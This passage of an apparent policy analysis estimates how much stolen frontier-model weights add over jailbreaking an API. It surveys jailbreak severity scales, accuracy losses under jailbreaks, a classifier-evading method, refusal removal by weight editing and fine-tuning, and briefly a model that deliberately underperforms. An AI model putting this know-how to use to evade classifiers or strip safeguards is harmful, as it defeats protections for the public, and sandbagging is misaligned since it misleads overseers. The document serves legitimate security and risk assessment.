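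Anthropic also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the safeguards before and after the fix and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That is useful evidence on r, the chance of finding a jailbreak at all, but it doesn't show how much of the model's ability Amazon's technique could release.

The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Moussouris had written that the weakness could not meaningfully be fixed and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. The first claim looks wrong, at least for this exact technique, but Anthropic concedes that the new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests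 more often.

### Two scales for rating jailbreaks

Officials and Anthropic had no agreed way to rate the jailbreak's severity. In July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released Version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. Both score a jailbreak on four criteria. The details of the Forum's framework below come from Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

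| | Anthropic's CJS scale | The Forum's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0: nothing beyond existing tools. 4: expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused | 0: nothing beyond existing models and tools. 3: the model attacks about as well as one without safeguards |
| Breadth | 0: works on a single vulnerability. Higher: works on more targets and types of attack | 0: works for one action or target. 3: works, without redesign, in at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
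| Ease of use, once known | Higher the less effort and skill with language models it takes | 0: a skilled person must steer it. 3: a novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of finding | 0: takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Top score: already public | 0: needs heavy spending, special access or special infrastructure. 3: anyone can look it up |
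| Overall rating | Sum of the four, converted to a level from CJS-0 (none) to CJS-4 (critical) | Sum of the four, converted to a rating from low to critical |

On Anthropic's scale, each level is several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the level, for instance if no quick fix exists, but may not lower it. A zero for capability gain ends the scoring at CJS-0, regardless of the other scores. In the Forum's framework, capability gain acts as both a floor and a ceiling for the rest. A zero there means that ordinary policies and security ratings should deal with the jailbreak, not that it is harmless. The Forum is taking comments until December 21, 2026 (also reported by Kumari in *Explained*), and advises against relying on the framework before then.

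Anthropic's top score for capability gain depends on how much the output helps an expert. The Forum's score compares the jailbroken model with the same model without safeguards, as k does, so a 3 means that k is near 1. For such a jailbreak, the formula for the added uplift of weights reduces to (e − r × c) × U. A thief would then gain only from not having to find the jailbreak, from nobody interrupting the task, and from whatever fine-tuning or the other uses of weights add to e.

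However, both scores also depend on what other tools can do, so neither measures k alone. In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, the jailbreak releases the same ability in 2021 and today, so k is 1 both times. But the severity score follows the product k × U, and U falls from large to zero once every scanner can find the flaw. Stolen weights would also add nothing to finding Log4Shell today.

Amazon's technique shows how much a score on Anthropic's scale depends on the first row of the table, capability gain. If Anthropic is right that weaker models do the same work, the gain is zero, the scoring stops and the result is CJS-0. If a reviewer found even a small gain on harder code, the other three scores would count. Two of them, ease of use and ease of discovery, would be near the top, because the technique is a three-word request that the press has printed. Anthropic drafted the zero-gain rule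 after the dispute, and it gives the result Anthropic had argued for. Still, the rule is sensible, and the Forum's version treats a zero in much the same way.

### Does a jailbroken model answer worse?

Even a universal jailbreak may make the model's answers worse. Many jailbreaks disguise the question, for example by writing it in a cipher, and the model has to work through the disguise before it can answer. Early jailbreak research often counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success. The StrongREJECT benchmark, which Souly and others published in 2024, also scored how specific and convincing the answers were. Many attacks that had looked successful produced poor answers. But the grader was another language model, which may not know whether a dangerous answer is correct.

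Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by using questions with known answers. They made models refuse questions on harmless subjects, jailbroke them, and marked their answers. Most of their tests used versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 that they had instructed or fine-tuned to refuse school mathematics or multiple-choice biology. They also reworded mathematics problems to mention bombs or drug trafficking, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku's own safety training made it refuse. As a control, they reworded the same problems to mention unicorns and magic potions, and kept only those the model could still solve.

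They defined the jailbreak tax as the share of accuracy that the jailbreak costs:

tax = (accuracy without restrictions − accuracy when jailbroken) / accuracy without restrictions

The jailbreak tax is the fraction of its accuracy that a model loses when jailbroken. It counts only questions the jailbroken model answered, so it doesn't include the chance that the jailbreak fails. If accuracy is a fair measure of ability, then k, the share of the model's ability that the jailbreak releases, is 1 minus the tax.

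The jailbreak tax, the share of its accuracy a model loses when jailbroken, ranged from almost nothing to about 91% across the eight jailbreaks tested. The largest loss came from PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt until the target complies. Under PAIR, the 70-billion-parameter Llama lost most of its accuracy on grade-school mathematics, even though the researchers had told the rewriting model to leave the question itself unchanged. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of an AI complying, reduced accuracy very little, but it succeeded on fewer than 20% of the biology questions. The largest loss on Claude 3.5 Haiku was 26%. Fine-tuning the model to stop refusing, which someone with the weights could do, left accuracy almost intact.

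The jailbreak tax was no higher on harder mathematics, and no lower on the largest Llama model (405 billion parameters) than on the smaller ones. If the second result had held for later models, developers could have counted on jailbreaks to make a model somewhat less useful to attackers.

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Most of the jailbreaks came from Anthropic's bug bounty, and 19 of them used ciphers. They used harmless multiple-choice science questions, mostly about biology. To mimic an attacker who tunes the prompt, they tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result. Averaged over the five benchmarks, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6, at its maximum reasoning setting, lost 7.7%.

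| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6 with reasoning | Opus 4.6 with reasoning, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |
| WMDP Bio (biosecurity knowledge) | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| VCT (virology, text only) | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
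| CloningScenarios (planning DNA cloning) | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |

These losses understate the damage to the weaker model because the scores include correct guesses. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing scores 25%. If we subtract 25 points from every score, Haiku 4.5's loss of ability on GPQA rises from 39% to 64%, while the loss for Opus 4.6 with reasoning rises from 6% to about 8%.

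The main reason for the gap is that stronger models are better at decoding the disguised text. Zhu and colleagues checked transcripts from three models and found that decoding the cipher correlated strongly with answering correctly (r = 0.79). Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Reasoning also helps. By a calculation from their published accuracies, Opus 4.6 lost about 11% without its maximum reasoning setting and 7.7% with it.

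The jailbreak tax has shrunk, but comparing the 2025 and 2026 headline figures exaggerates the decline. The 2026 study tested only jailbreaks that use fixed templates, so it left out PAIR and the similar attack TAP, which had the largest tax in 2025. The trend within the 2026 study is better evidence, because every model faced the same jailbreaks, and nearly all of them reduced the ability of stronger models by the same amount as weaker ones or less. The study covers only one company's models, none as strong as Fable 5.

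An attacker can also choose a better jailbreak than the average one. Boundary Point Jailbreaking (BPJ), which Davies of AISI and others published in 2026, uses an automated search to find a string of text that misleads the classifier when placed before a question. The question stays in plain language, so the model has nothing to decode. With BPJ, Opus 4.6 with reasoning lost 2% of its accuracy. On 25 harmful biology prompts, 92–100% of the exchanges got past Anthropic's deployed classifiers, depending on the model. No other jailbreak in the set evaded the classifiers so reliably with so little loss of accuracy. One that hid questions as ciphers in number sequences got 52–92% of exchanges past the classifiers but reduced accuracy by about a third, and most of the rest hardly ever got through.

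The BPJ result comes from only 25 prompts, and 23 successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 74% to 99%. The evasion rate also counts every exchange the classifier let through, which could include some the model itself refused. Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy on harmless questions, so they had to assume that the loss would be the same on harmful ones. However, they work for Anthropic, which would look safer if jailbreaks made the answers worse, and they still advise developers not to count on such a loss when arguing that a model is safe to release.

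Results so far are different for tasks that an AI agent carries out over many steps. Zhu and colleagues adapted nine jailbreaks to a set of 30 open-ended biology tasks in which a helpful-only Opus 4.6 searched the web and delegated work to copies of itself. The jailbreaks lowered the average score from 58.6% to about 35%, a relative loss of 40%. One simple cipher lowered the score by only 1.7%, while the most damaging jailbreak lowered it by 75.6%. BPJ also did badly on these tasks. The researchers blame their own set-up, because the text that carried the attack distracted the model from its instructions.

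The 40% figure is preliminary and could be wrong in either direction. The agents slipped back into plain language in a quarter to three quarters of their turns, where a monitor could have caught them, and they might have lost more ability if they had stayed in cipher throughout. But a more careful attacker might find a method that loses less. Nikolić and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, AgentHarm, which found little loss on agent tasks but tried only one jailbreak.

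### An estimate of k

A 7.7% loss of accuracy does not imply a k of 0.92, because k multiplies U, the uplift over what the attacker could get elsewhere. When U is small, even a small loss of accuracy can remove most of it. On GPQA, Opus 4.6 with reasoning scores 92.4%, and the weaker Opus 4.5 scores 83.3% with no jailbreak. For an attacker who can already use Opus 4.5 freely, the uplift from Opus 4.6 is therefore 9.1 points. The average jailbreak lowers Opus 4.6's score by 5.1 points, which leaves an uplift of 4.0 points, so k is 0.44 even though the model keeps 94% of its accuracy.

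The next table repeats the calculation for all five benchmarks, using Zhu and colleagues' published accuracies. Haiku 4.5 represents a weak alternative and Opus 4.5 a strong one, and in both cases the attacker can use the alternative without restrictions.

| Benchmark | Share of accuracy kept | k if the alternative is Haiku 4.5 | k if the alternative is Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
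| WMDP Bio | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0 |
| VCT | 0.94 | 0.81 | No uplift to release |
| ProtocolQA | 1.00 | 1.00 | No uplift to release |
| CloningScenarios | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0 |

The zeros mean that the jailbroken model did worse than the free alternative. On CloningScenarios, the unrestricted Opus 4.6 beats Opus 4.5 by 21 points, and the average jailbreak loses all of that lead. An attacker with the weights would keep all 21 points, because they would not have to hide the question from a classifier. So even a jailbreak tax that looks negligible can make the weights worth stealing if the stolen model is only somewhat better than what the attacker already has.

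A better jailbreak closes most of this gap. If BPJ's 2% loss applied evenly to every benchmark, k against Opus 4.5 would be about 0.8 on GPQA and 0.9 on CloningScenarios. A reasonable estimate of k is 0.8 to 0.95 for a skilled attacker who asks questions and uses the best available technique. An attacker who relies on ciphers against a well-defended model may get less than half of the uplift, and one with only a minor jailbreak gets almost none.

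For long agent tasks, the 40% tax suggests a k of about 0.6 when the attacker has no useful alternative, and less when they have one. A k that low would make the weights much more valuable. For an expert team with r at 0.7, and assuming for now that nothing interrupts the task, the jailbroken API yields 0.63 U if k is 0.9 and 0.42 U if k is 0.6. With e at 1, the added uplift of the weights rises from 0.37 U to 0.58 U.

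## How completely can someone who holds the weights remove the safeguards?

Refusal training is the only safeguard that comes with the weights. The classifiers are separate models, and even a thief who copied them could leave them off. If the thief can remove the refusals completely without damaging the model, e in the formula is 1, and any remaining refusals or damage lower it.

Almost all the evidence comes from open-weight models, because outside researchers can't get the weights of closed ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, concludes that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones, though many users lack the skill or motive to do it.

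### Why refusals are easy to remove

Each layer of a language model passes a long list of numbers to the next. In 2024 Arditi and others found that refusal depended on a single direction, or fixed pattern, in those numbers in all 13 open chat models they tested, the largest with 72 billion parameters. When they suppressed the pattern, the models stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused. *Willing but Unable* (2026), a study of code-writing models, describes this suppression as a permanent edit to the weights that needs no further training and preserves general abilities. Practitioners call it abliteration.

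*Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026) tested 24 open-weight models, from 0.6 billion to about 1 trillion parameters. In the biggest models, refusal was spread across many layers, so editing a few middle layers was no longer enough to remove it. A broader edit of the same kind still worked on several of them, including the largest.

Fine-tuning also removes refusals. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a governance paper, lists studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples undid a model's safety training. Fine-tuning on harmless data weakened it too.

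Both methods probably work because safety training changes when a model uses its knowledge but doesn't remove that knowledge. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites a study in which a common form of safety training left a model's ability to produce toxic text intact and taught the model only to bypass it.

### Time and money

In May 2026 the Financial Times, working with the AI safety group Alice, tried a free tool for removing safeguards on Meta's Llama 3.3. The modified model answered questions that the original had refused. The tool's author claimed that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total (*AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, Irish Times reprint, 2026).

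In a more demanding test in April, independent researchers evaluated Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. According to Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, they had an expert red-teamer fine-tune the model until it gave detailed help with weapons and terrorist attacks. The July issue of CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, gave an often-quoted price of under $200 for removing the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model. That figure is from a 2023 experiment on Llama 2, an older model.

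| Who removed the refusals | Model | Time or cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers in 2023, cited in CTC Sentinel | Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | Under $200 | About 1% of harmful requests refused |
| Financial Times, 2026 | Llama 3.3 | Under 10 minutes, no specialist hardware | Answered questions it had refused before |
| The removal tool's author, by his own account | Gemma 4 (Google) | Within 90 minutes of the model's release | Not measured |
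| Expert red-teamer, 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Under $500 and about 10 hours | Refusals on standard tests fell from 100% to 5% |
| Hadetskyi and colleagues, 2026 | 24 models, up to Kimi K2 | About 600 processor-hours for all 24 | Mixed; several models lost most of their refusals |

The 600 processor-hours average 25 per model, or about three hours on the eight-processor server that Hadetskyi and colleagues used, though the larger models must have taken longer. A year earlier, the software in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) could remove refusals from models of up to roughly 300 billion parameters on one eight-processor server. The 2026 experiment handled a trillion parameters on eight newer processors. Anyone with the hardware to run a stolen frontier model therefore probably has enough to remove its refusals.

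Ten hours of expert work is not much more than the 7 hours AISI's experts needed for a universal biology jailbreak on a leading 2025 system. But the thief does the work only once, and the developer can't patch the result.

Nobody outside the companies has shown that the safeguards on the newest frontier models can be removed easily. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, writes in the CTC Sentinel article that people have removed the guardrails from large open-weight systems within days of release, but that it isn't publicly known whether this works on the latest ones. He knows of no major open-weight release whose developer published an attempt to remove its own model's safeguards. He thinks removal probably works on all of them.

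### How many refusals remain

Tech Against Terrorism asked 27 models for help with terrorism, in single requests with no jailbreaks. Two were versions whose safeguards other people had removed and which they had then published. CTC Sentinel reports that these two complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Across all the models, 57% of responses were full refusals. Ordinary models complied more often when the request included a claimed research purpose (42%) than when it included an openly harmful one (17%), so many of them had weak safeguards to begin with.

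Young ran the most careful comparison. He took an older and a newer release from each of several model families, applied four or five removal methods to each, and tested the edited models on 972 harmful prompts. An automatic judge decided which answers were refusals. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each of the larger models refused before the edit and after the most effective method.

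| Family | Older release: before | Older: after | Newer release: before | Newer: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (Alibaba), 2.5-32B and 3.8-27B | 76.8% | 3.9% | 89.9% | 14.0% |
| Gemma (Google), 2-27B and 4-31B | 88.3% | 26.6% | 89.3% | 0.6% |
| OLMo (Allen AI), 2-32B and 3.1-32B | 83.2% | 3.6% | 84.1% | 10.8% |
| Mistral Small, 2409 and 3.2 | 55.7% | 3.7% | 73.6% | 4.0% |

Removing refusals wasn't consistently harder in newer models. Gemma 4 refused about as much as Gemma 2 before the edit and almost nothing afterwards, so a high refusal rate beforehand doesn't predict much resistance to the edit. This matters for GPT-6 Astra, whose refusals are much stronger than its predecessor's. Stronger refusals could still be harder to remove, but Young's results give no reason to assume so.

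The remaining refusal rates are also upper bounds, because Young limited each search to 100 trials and allowed only edits that barely changed the model's answers to harmless prompts. Hobbyists published stripped versions of two of the newer models with lower refusal rates, 1.4% for Qwen and 0.7% for OLMo. When Young repeated the process on two smaller models with a different random seed, the refusal rate typically changed by 9 percentage points, so a thief can run it several times and keep the copy that refuses least.

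A low refusal rate does not always mean full compliance. A second automatic judge rated only about three quarters of the non-refusals from Young's edited models as harmful. Hadetskyi and colleagues found that their edited models answered requests similar to the examples used to make the edit, but complied less the further a request was from those examples. On Kimi K2, refusals of cybersecurity requests fell from 100% to 7% on their own prompts, but only from 88% to 51% on prompts from published benchmarks. This is partly because they wanted to remove only cybersecurity refusals. Their method didn't work at all on a few models, such as Mistral Large, although they concede that other tools can remove refusals from these models too, if the user doesn't mind losing them on every subject.

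Leftover refusals are a much smaller obstacle to a thief than to an API user. Suppose a project needs 20 answers and the stripped model refuses 5% of the time, independently for each request. The chance of getting all 20 without a refusal is only about 36%. But the thief can rephrase and ask again as many times as needed, whereas an API user who kept retrying could lose the account.

### What removal costs in ability

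Young gave his edited models five tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and programming. Across 42 edited models, the average score changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 percentage points. Hadetskyi and colleagues used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and found that DeepSeek-V3's score fell by 2.8 points and no other model's fell by more than 0.6. The researchers who fine-tuned Kimi K2.5 also reported that it kept nearly all its capabilities.

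These tests could miss some kinds of damage. MMLU answers are single letters, so the test would not show whether a model had become worse at long chains of reasoning. Young cites a study in which stripped models made more optimistic decisions on a task that had never triggered a refusal. Removal can also badly damage a model. One variant of the edit, which removed refusals more thoroughly, lowered Gemma 4's scores by an average of 21 points, and by 53 points on one programming test. An attacker who ran a few benchmarks would spot this and use another version, but one who downloaded a stripped model without testing it might not notice.

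The jailbreaks in Zhu and colleagues' study give a rough comparison. The losses for the typical jailbreak are averages over their five science benchmarks.

| Way of getting past refusals | Models | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Typical jailbreak | Opus 4.6 with reasoning | About 7 points |
| Typical jailbreak | Haiku 4.5 | About 20 points |
| Best jailbreak (BPJ) | Opus 4.6 with reasoning | 2% of its accuracy |
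| Editing the weights | Young's 42 edited models | Between a loss of 4.2 points and a gain of 0.9 |
| Editing the weights | Hadetskyi and colleagues' 24 models | At most 2.8 points, usually under 0.6 |

The models and benchmarks differ, so small gaps in the table mean little. Removing refusals from the weights clearly lowers accuracy less than a typical jailbreak does, and about as little as the best one. For plain questions, a skilled attacker who already has a jailbreak like BPJ would therefore gain little accuracy from the weights.

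As with k, a small loss matters more when the stolen model is only slightly better than the alternatives. Opus 4.6 leads Opus 4.5 by 9.1 points on GPQA. If removing the safeguards lowered its score by 4.2 points, e would be 0.54; if the loss were 1 point, e would be 0.89. The published stripped versions that Young tested scored within about 1 point of the originals, so a careful thief should end up nearer 0.89.

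Removing refusals does not make a model more capable. In one experiment that Young cites, an edit raised a model's compliance with unsafe requests from 10% to 47%, but its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. Another study he cites found that code models with their refusals removed agreed to insert vulnerabilities into software, but how well they did it depended on their size.

Dombrowski and colleagues built this distinction into a measure they call the safety gap. They estimate a model's effective dangerous capability by multiplying its accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons and hacking, by the share of dangerous requests it complies with. The safety gap is how much that product rises when someone removes the safeguards. In the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, the gap widened as the models got larger. To see why, suppose a small model scores 40%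 and a large one 80%, and removing the safeguards raises compliance from 5% to 95% in both. The gap is then 0.36 for the small model and 0.72 for the large one, because the large model is more capable. Stealing a stronger model therefore gives the thief more, even if its refusal training is no worse.

### Does activation steering add ability?

Someone who holds the weights can also steer the model without changing them. They add a pattern to its internal signals, at a strength they choose, and the model's behaviour shifts toward what the pattern represents.

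The clearest effect is on models' willingness to answer. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) steered three small open-weight models (two Llamas and a Gemma) with patterns derived from harmless data, aiming to make them more useful, as a developer might. Steering towards compliance cut Gemma's refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%. But it also made all three models easier to jailbreak, with attacks succeeding up to 99% of the time. Even steering that only encouraged answers in JSON, a standard data format, weakened the safeguards.

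Steering towards JSON raised the share of correctly formatted answers by 6 to 13 percentage points, depending on the model. This is a real improvement in following instructions, but an attacker could also fix the format with ordinary software. Xiong and colleagues measured usefulness by refusals and formatting, so their results don't show whether steering helps a model solve harder problems.

Steering may not be a reliable way to remove refusals from large models. *White box attacks on the best open weight model*, a 2026 LessWrong post, tested several kinds of steering on Kimi K2.5. Steering removed the model's bias towards the Chinese Communist Party's positions very effectively but worked much less well on refusals. This is one person's experiment with simple methods, but fine-tuning reduced the same model's refusals to 5%.

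Steering could do more than make a model comply when a developer has trained the finished model to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, as some do. Dombrowski and colleagues cite work in which steering brought such knowledge back, which a jailbreak that only persuades the model to answer might not do. Steering could also recover ability in a model that deliberately underperforms, as Anthropic's helpful-only model did on a small fraction of tasks. In both cases the model already had the ability, so e would move back towards 1 but not above it. For e to exceed 1, steering would have to raise scores on hard tasks above what good prompting achieves, and none of these experiments tested that.

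### What the probabilities reveal

Before a language model writes each token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a logit. A standard formula turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i) / (sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j)

Whoever runs the model can read the probability it assigns to every possible next token. Dombrowski and colleagues used these probabilities to measure what a model knows separately from whether it will share it. They gave the model a multiple-choice question and took whichever of A, B, C and D had the highest probability as its answer, even if the model was more likely to begin with a refusal.

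For example, suppose the logits are 5 for a refusal, 2 for A, 1 for B, and 0 each for C and D, and everything else is negligible. The model refuses about 92% of the time. Of the remaining probability, A has 61%, B has 22%, and C and D have 8% each. A user who sees only text would usually get a refusal, while someone reading the logits would immediately see that the model favours A, and by how much.

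The probabilities a model assigns to possible answers are useful to an attacker who can't check an answer, because they rank the candidates and give some idea of the model's confidence. They add no knowledge beyond what the model has already learned, and the model can assign a high probability to a wrong answer. They are also less informative for long answers. A correct paragraph can be worded in many ways, so the probability of any one version is tiny and reflects the wording as much as the content.

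API users can recover much of this information without seeing any logits. If a jailbreak removes the refusal in the example, asking the question 100 times and counting the answers will usually put A's share within about 10 points of the true 61%. Repeated sampling costs more and leaves a record, but the expense is small for a single question. Where an API provides logits, holding the weights adds little except the full list. An API attacker still needs a jailbreak first, because a request that a classifier blocks returns no probabilities.

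Stolen weights can also help an attacker find jailbreaks for other models, which the formula leaves out. Some automated methods for finding jailbreaks need direct access to a model's internals, and the International AI Safety Report warns that attackers may use open-weight models to find flaws in similar closed ones. Someone with a stolen copy of Fable 5 could search it for weaknesses that its successor shares. They would learn about the refusal training but not about the classifiers, which are the stronger barrier on the API.

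### Tamper-resistant weights

Developers can try to make refusals harder to remove. Young's survey of the research includes some large improvements, mostly on models with about 8 billion parameters.

| Defence | Undefended model | Defended model |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to keep refusing when the refusal signal is suppressed | 53% of attacks succeed | 10% succeed |
| Training on longer refusals, which spread the signal over the whole answer | Refusals fall by 70–80% | Refusals fall by at most 10% |
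| Planting decoy signals that mislead the editing tool | 88.7% of attacks succeed | 18% succeed |
| Resisting harmful fine-tuning, when the attacker edits the weights instead | 99% of attacks succeed | 79–98% succeed |

The last row shows the main weakness, which is that a defence against one way of removing refusals may do little against another. Whoever holds the weights can choose the method after the defence is in place. In that experiment the attacker tried 96 variants of a simple edit and kept the best. Dombrowski and colleagues also cite work in which slightly different training settings defeated safeguards that their inventors had presented as tamper-resistant. A thief can make as many attempts as the hardware allows, and a failed attempt only wastes time.

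One unusual defence lets the attacker remove the model's refusals, but the model then answers most hazardous questions with false information. Against a novice who can't tell good instructions from bad, this could reduce e far more than a refusal would. An expert would probably notice, and could check the answers against another model. If Casper and colleagues are right that enough fine-tuning undoes any safeguard, this one too would only increase the work a thief has to do.

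### Filtered training data

If dangerous material is filtered out of the training data, the model never learns it, so a thief can't get it by removing refusals. Filtering therefore reduces U itself, for both jailbreakers and thieves.

Casper and colleagues report that two 2025 studies substantially reduced models' knowledge of biological risks by filtering their training data. One used a filter that took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, although it also removed many harmless documents. Filtering seems to work best when it removes data on a whole field of science. It works less well for narrow topics and doesn't durably change simple tendencies, such as whether a model refuses. Results also depend on how the filtering is done, and another 2025 study found one version ineffective on gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of open-weight models. Developers rarely publish how much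 data they removed, so it is hard to tell why one attempt worked and another failed.

Cyberattacks are a harder case because the knowledge needed to attack software overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to write and defend it. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, may be an accidental test of leaving offensive examples out of training. It scored well on general benchmarks, but in a joint British and American government evaluation described in CTC Sentinel, it reached only step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, against 28.5 for the best American systems. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests an explanation. A US official has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic's classifiers block advanced offensive requests, so those outputs would contain few examples of such work. If that is right, leaving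 out one kind of data produced a model that was strong in general but weaker at hacking. However, the accusation is unproven, and K3 could be weaker for other reasons.

Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that filtering could also leave a model unable to recognise when someone was using it maliciously. If the model were behind an API, the classifiers would then have to catch more of the misuse.

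Filtering training data would do the most to limit misuse of stolen weights for the most capable closed models, but their developers also have the most reason not to do it. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share weights, so filtering Fable 5's training data would also have taken the cybersecurity and biology abilities away from the vetted partners who use Mythos 5, unless Anthropic had trained a separate model for the public. A thief who took the shared weights would get those abilities too.

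## Does fine-tuning on specialised data bring out more than prompting does?

Someone who strips the refusals from stolen weights gets roughly what a perfect jailbreak would give, so e is about 1. It can rise above 1 if further training makes the model better at the attacker's task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists such training as a separate danger of open-weight models, alongside the removal of safeguards, but doesn't estimate how much it adds.

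Fine-tuning can stop a model refusing, draw out ability that the model has but doesn't show when asked, or teach it something it never learned. An attacker with a good jailbreak has already got past the refusals, so only the other two effects are reasons to prefer the weights. Experiments often fail to separate the three effects because they compare a fine-tuned model with an original that refused to answer. It is more useful to compare the fine-tuned model with a helpful-only version of the original, prompted as well as possible.

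Suppose the helpful-only model scores s on some test, the attacker's best alternative scores b, and fine-tuning adds g points. If every point is worth the same to the attacker, U is s − b and

e = 1 + g / (s − b)

If s is 50 and fine-tuning adds 4 points, e is 1.1 for an attacker whose alternative scores 10 and 1.4 for one whose alternative scores 40. Both attackers gain 4 points over prompting, because (e − 1) × U always equals g. A large e can therefore come from a small gain, so g is the better number to look for.

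### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two gpt-oss models, OpenAI ran the most detailed public test of this kind, in which researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

The researchers imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training software, specialised data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but unable to build such a model from scratch. They relied mainly on reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts at a task and strengthens whatever led to the good ones. They ran it on the software OpenAI uses to train its reasoning models.

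The researchers first made a helpful-only version by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. It almost never refused, and it scored about as well as before on general tests such as GPQA. For biology, they then trained the model to use a web browser while answering public and in-house biology questions and finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. For hacking, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player must break into a deliberately flawed system to find hidden text. The model had a terminal, common security tools and a browser that blocked any site with solutions. The researchers kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

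They compared the results with those of o3, a stronger closed model from OpenAI. In biology they used a helpful-only version of o3 to represent what an attacker could get by jailbreaking o3.

| Biology test | Mark set by human experts | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against the experts | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written questions about biological threats | 20% | Above | Behind |
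| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge | 80% | Below | About level |
| Finding errors in published protocols | 54% | Below | Behind |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Below | Behind |

On the multiple-choice test, Wallace and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3, while the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports a higher score for o3. On a separate set of tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1. In the professional hacking contests, it scored 3 points lower than o3. Without hints, every model scored zero on OpenAI's five simulated networks.

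OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned versions had not reached "High" capability in either field. In biology, "High" means a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. This finding contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

Newer models have since overtaken o3, so it matters little today that gpt-oss stayed below it. But it is still useful to know how much the training added to gpt-oss's own capabilities.

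### The fine-tuned model against the helpful-only one

Hacking gives the cleaner comparison because the original gpt-oss never refused on the hacking tests, and so was already as good as a helpful-only model there. After the training, its score on the professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error. Wallace and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked examples, using successful solutions from a precursor of o3, but that didn't help either. None of the extra methods they tried for hacking added more than four percentage points, so g was a few points at most and may have been zero.

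In biology the training helped more, but the gain had several causes. The long written questions were the only test on which the released model often refused. It scored zero there, so much of the improvement on that test came from ending the refusals. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the overall biology gain to the end of refusals and to the browsing tool, and some of it to better biology skills. A jailbreak also gets past refusals, and users of commercial services can often search the web without having the weights. The researchers had added exercises in finding errors in protocols because initial experiments showed that the model lagged furthest behind experts on this task, but it still fell short of them after the training.

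This evidence has some gaps. When every model scores zero on the simulated networks, the test can't detect a modest improvement. The training data covered only some of the relevant skills; it included many cryptography puzzles but no real, previously unknown software flaws. The tools were also basic, and Wallace and colleagues cite several studies in which better tools raised performance.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement that also let OpenAI approve what METR published. OpenAI's model card lists nine of the 17 recommendations in METR (2025) as adopted. OpenAI considered only proposals it could carry out in 14 business days with data it could obtain. That limit was reasonable for a company with a release date, but a government with stolen weights could spend a year on the same work. METR also criticised OpenAI for not publishing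 the scores that would count as "High", so outsiders can't tell how close the fine-tuned model came.

### Abilities a model hides

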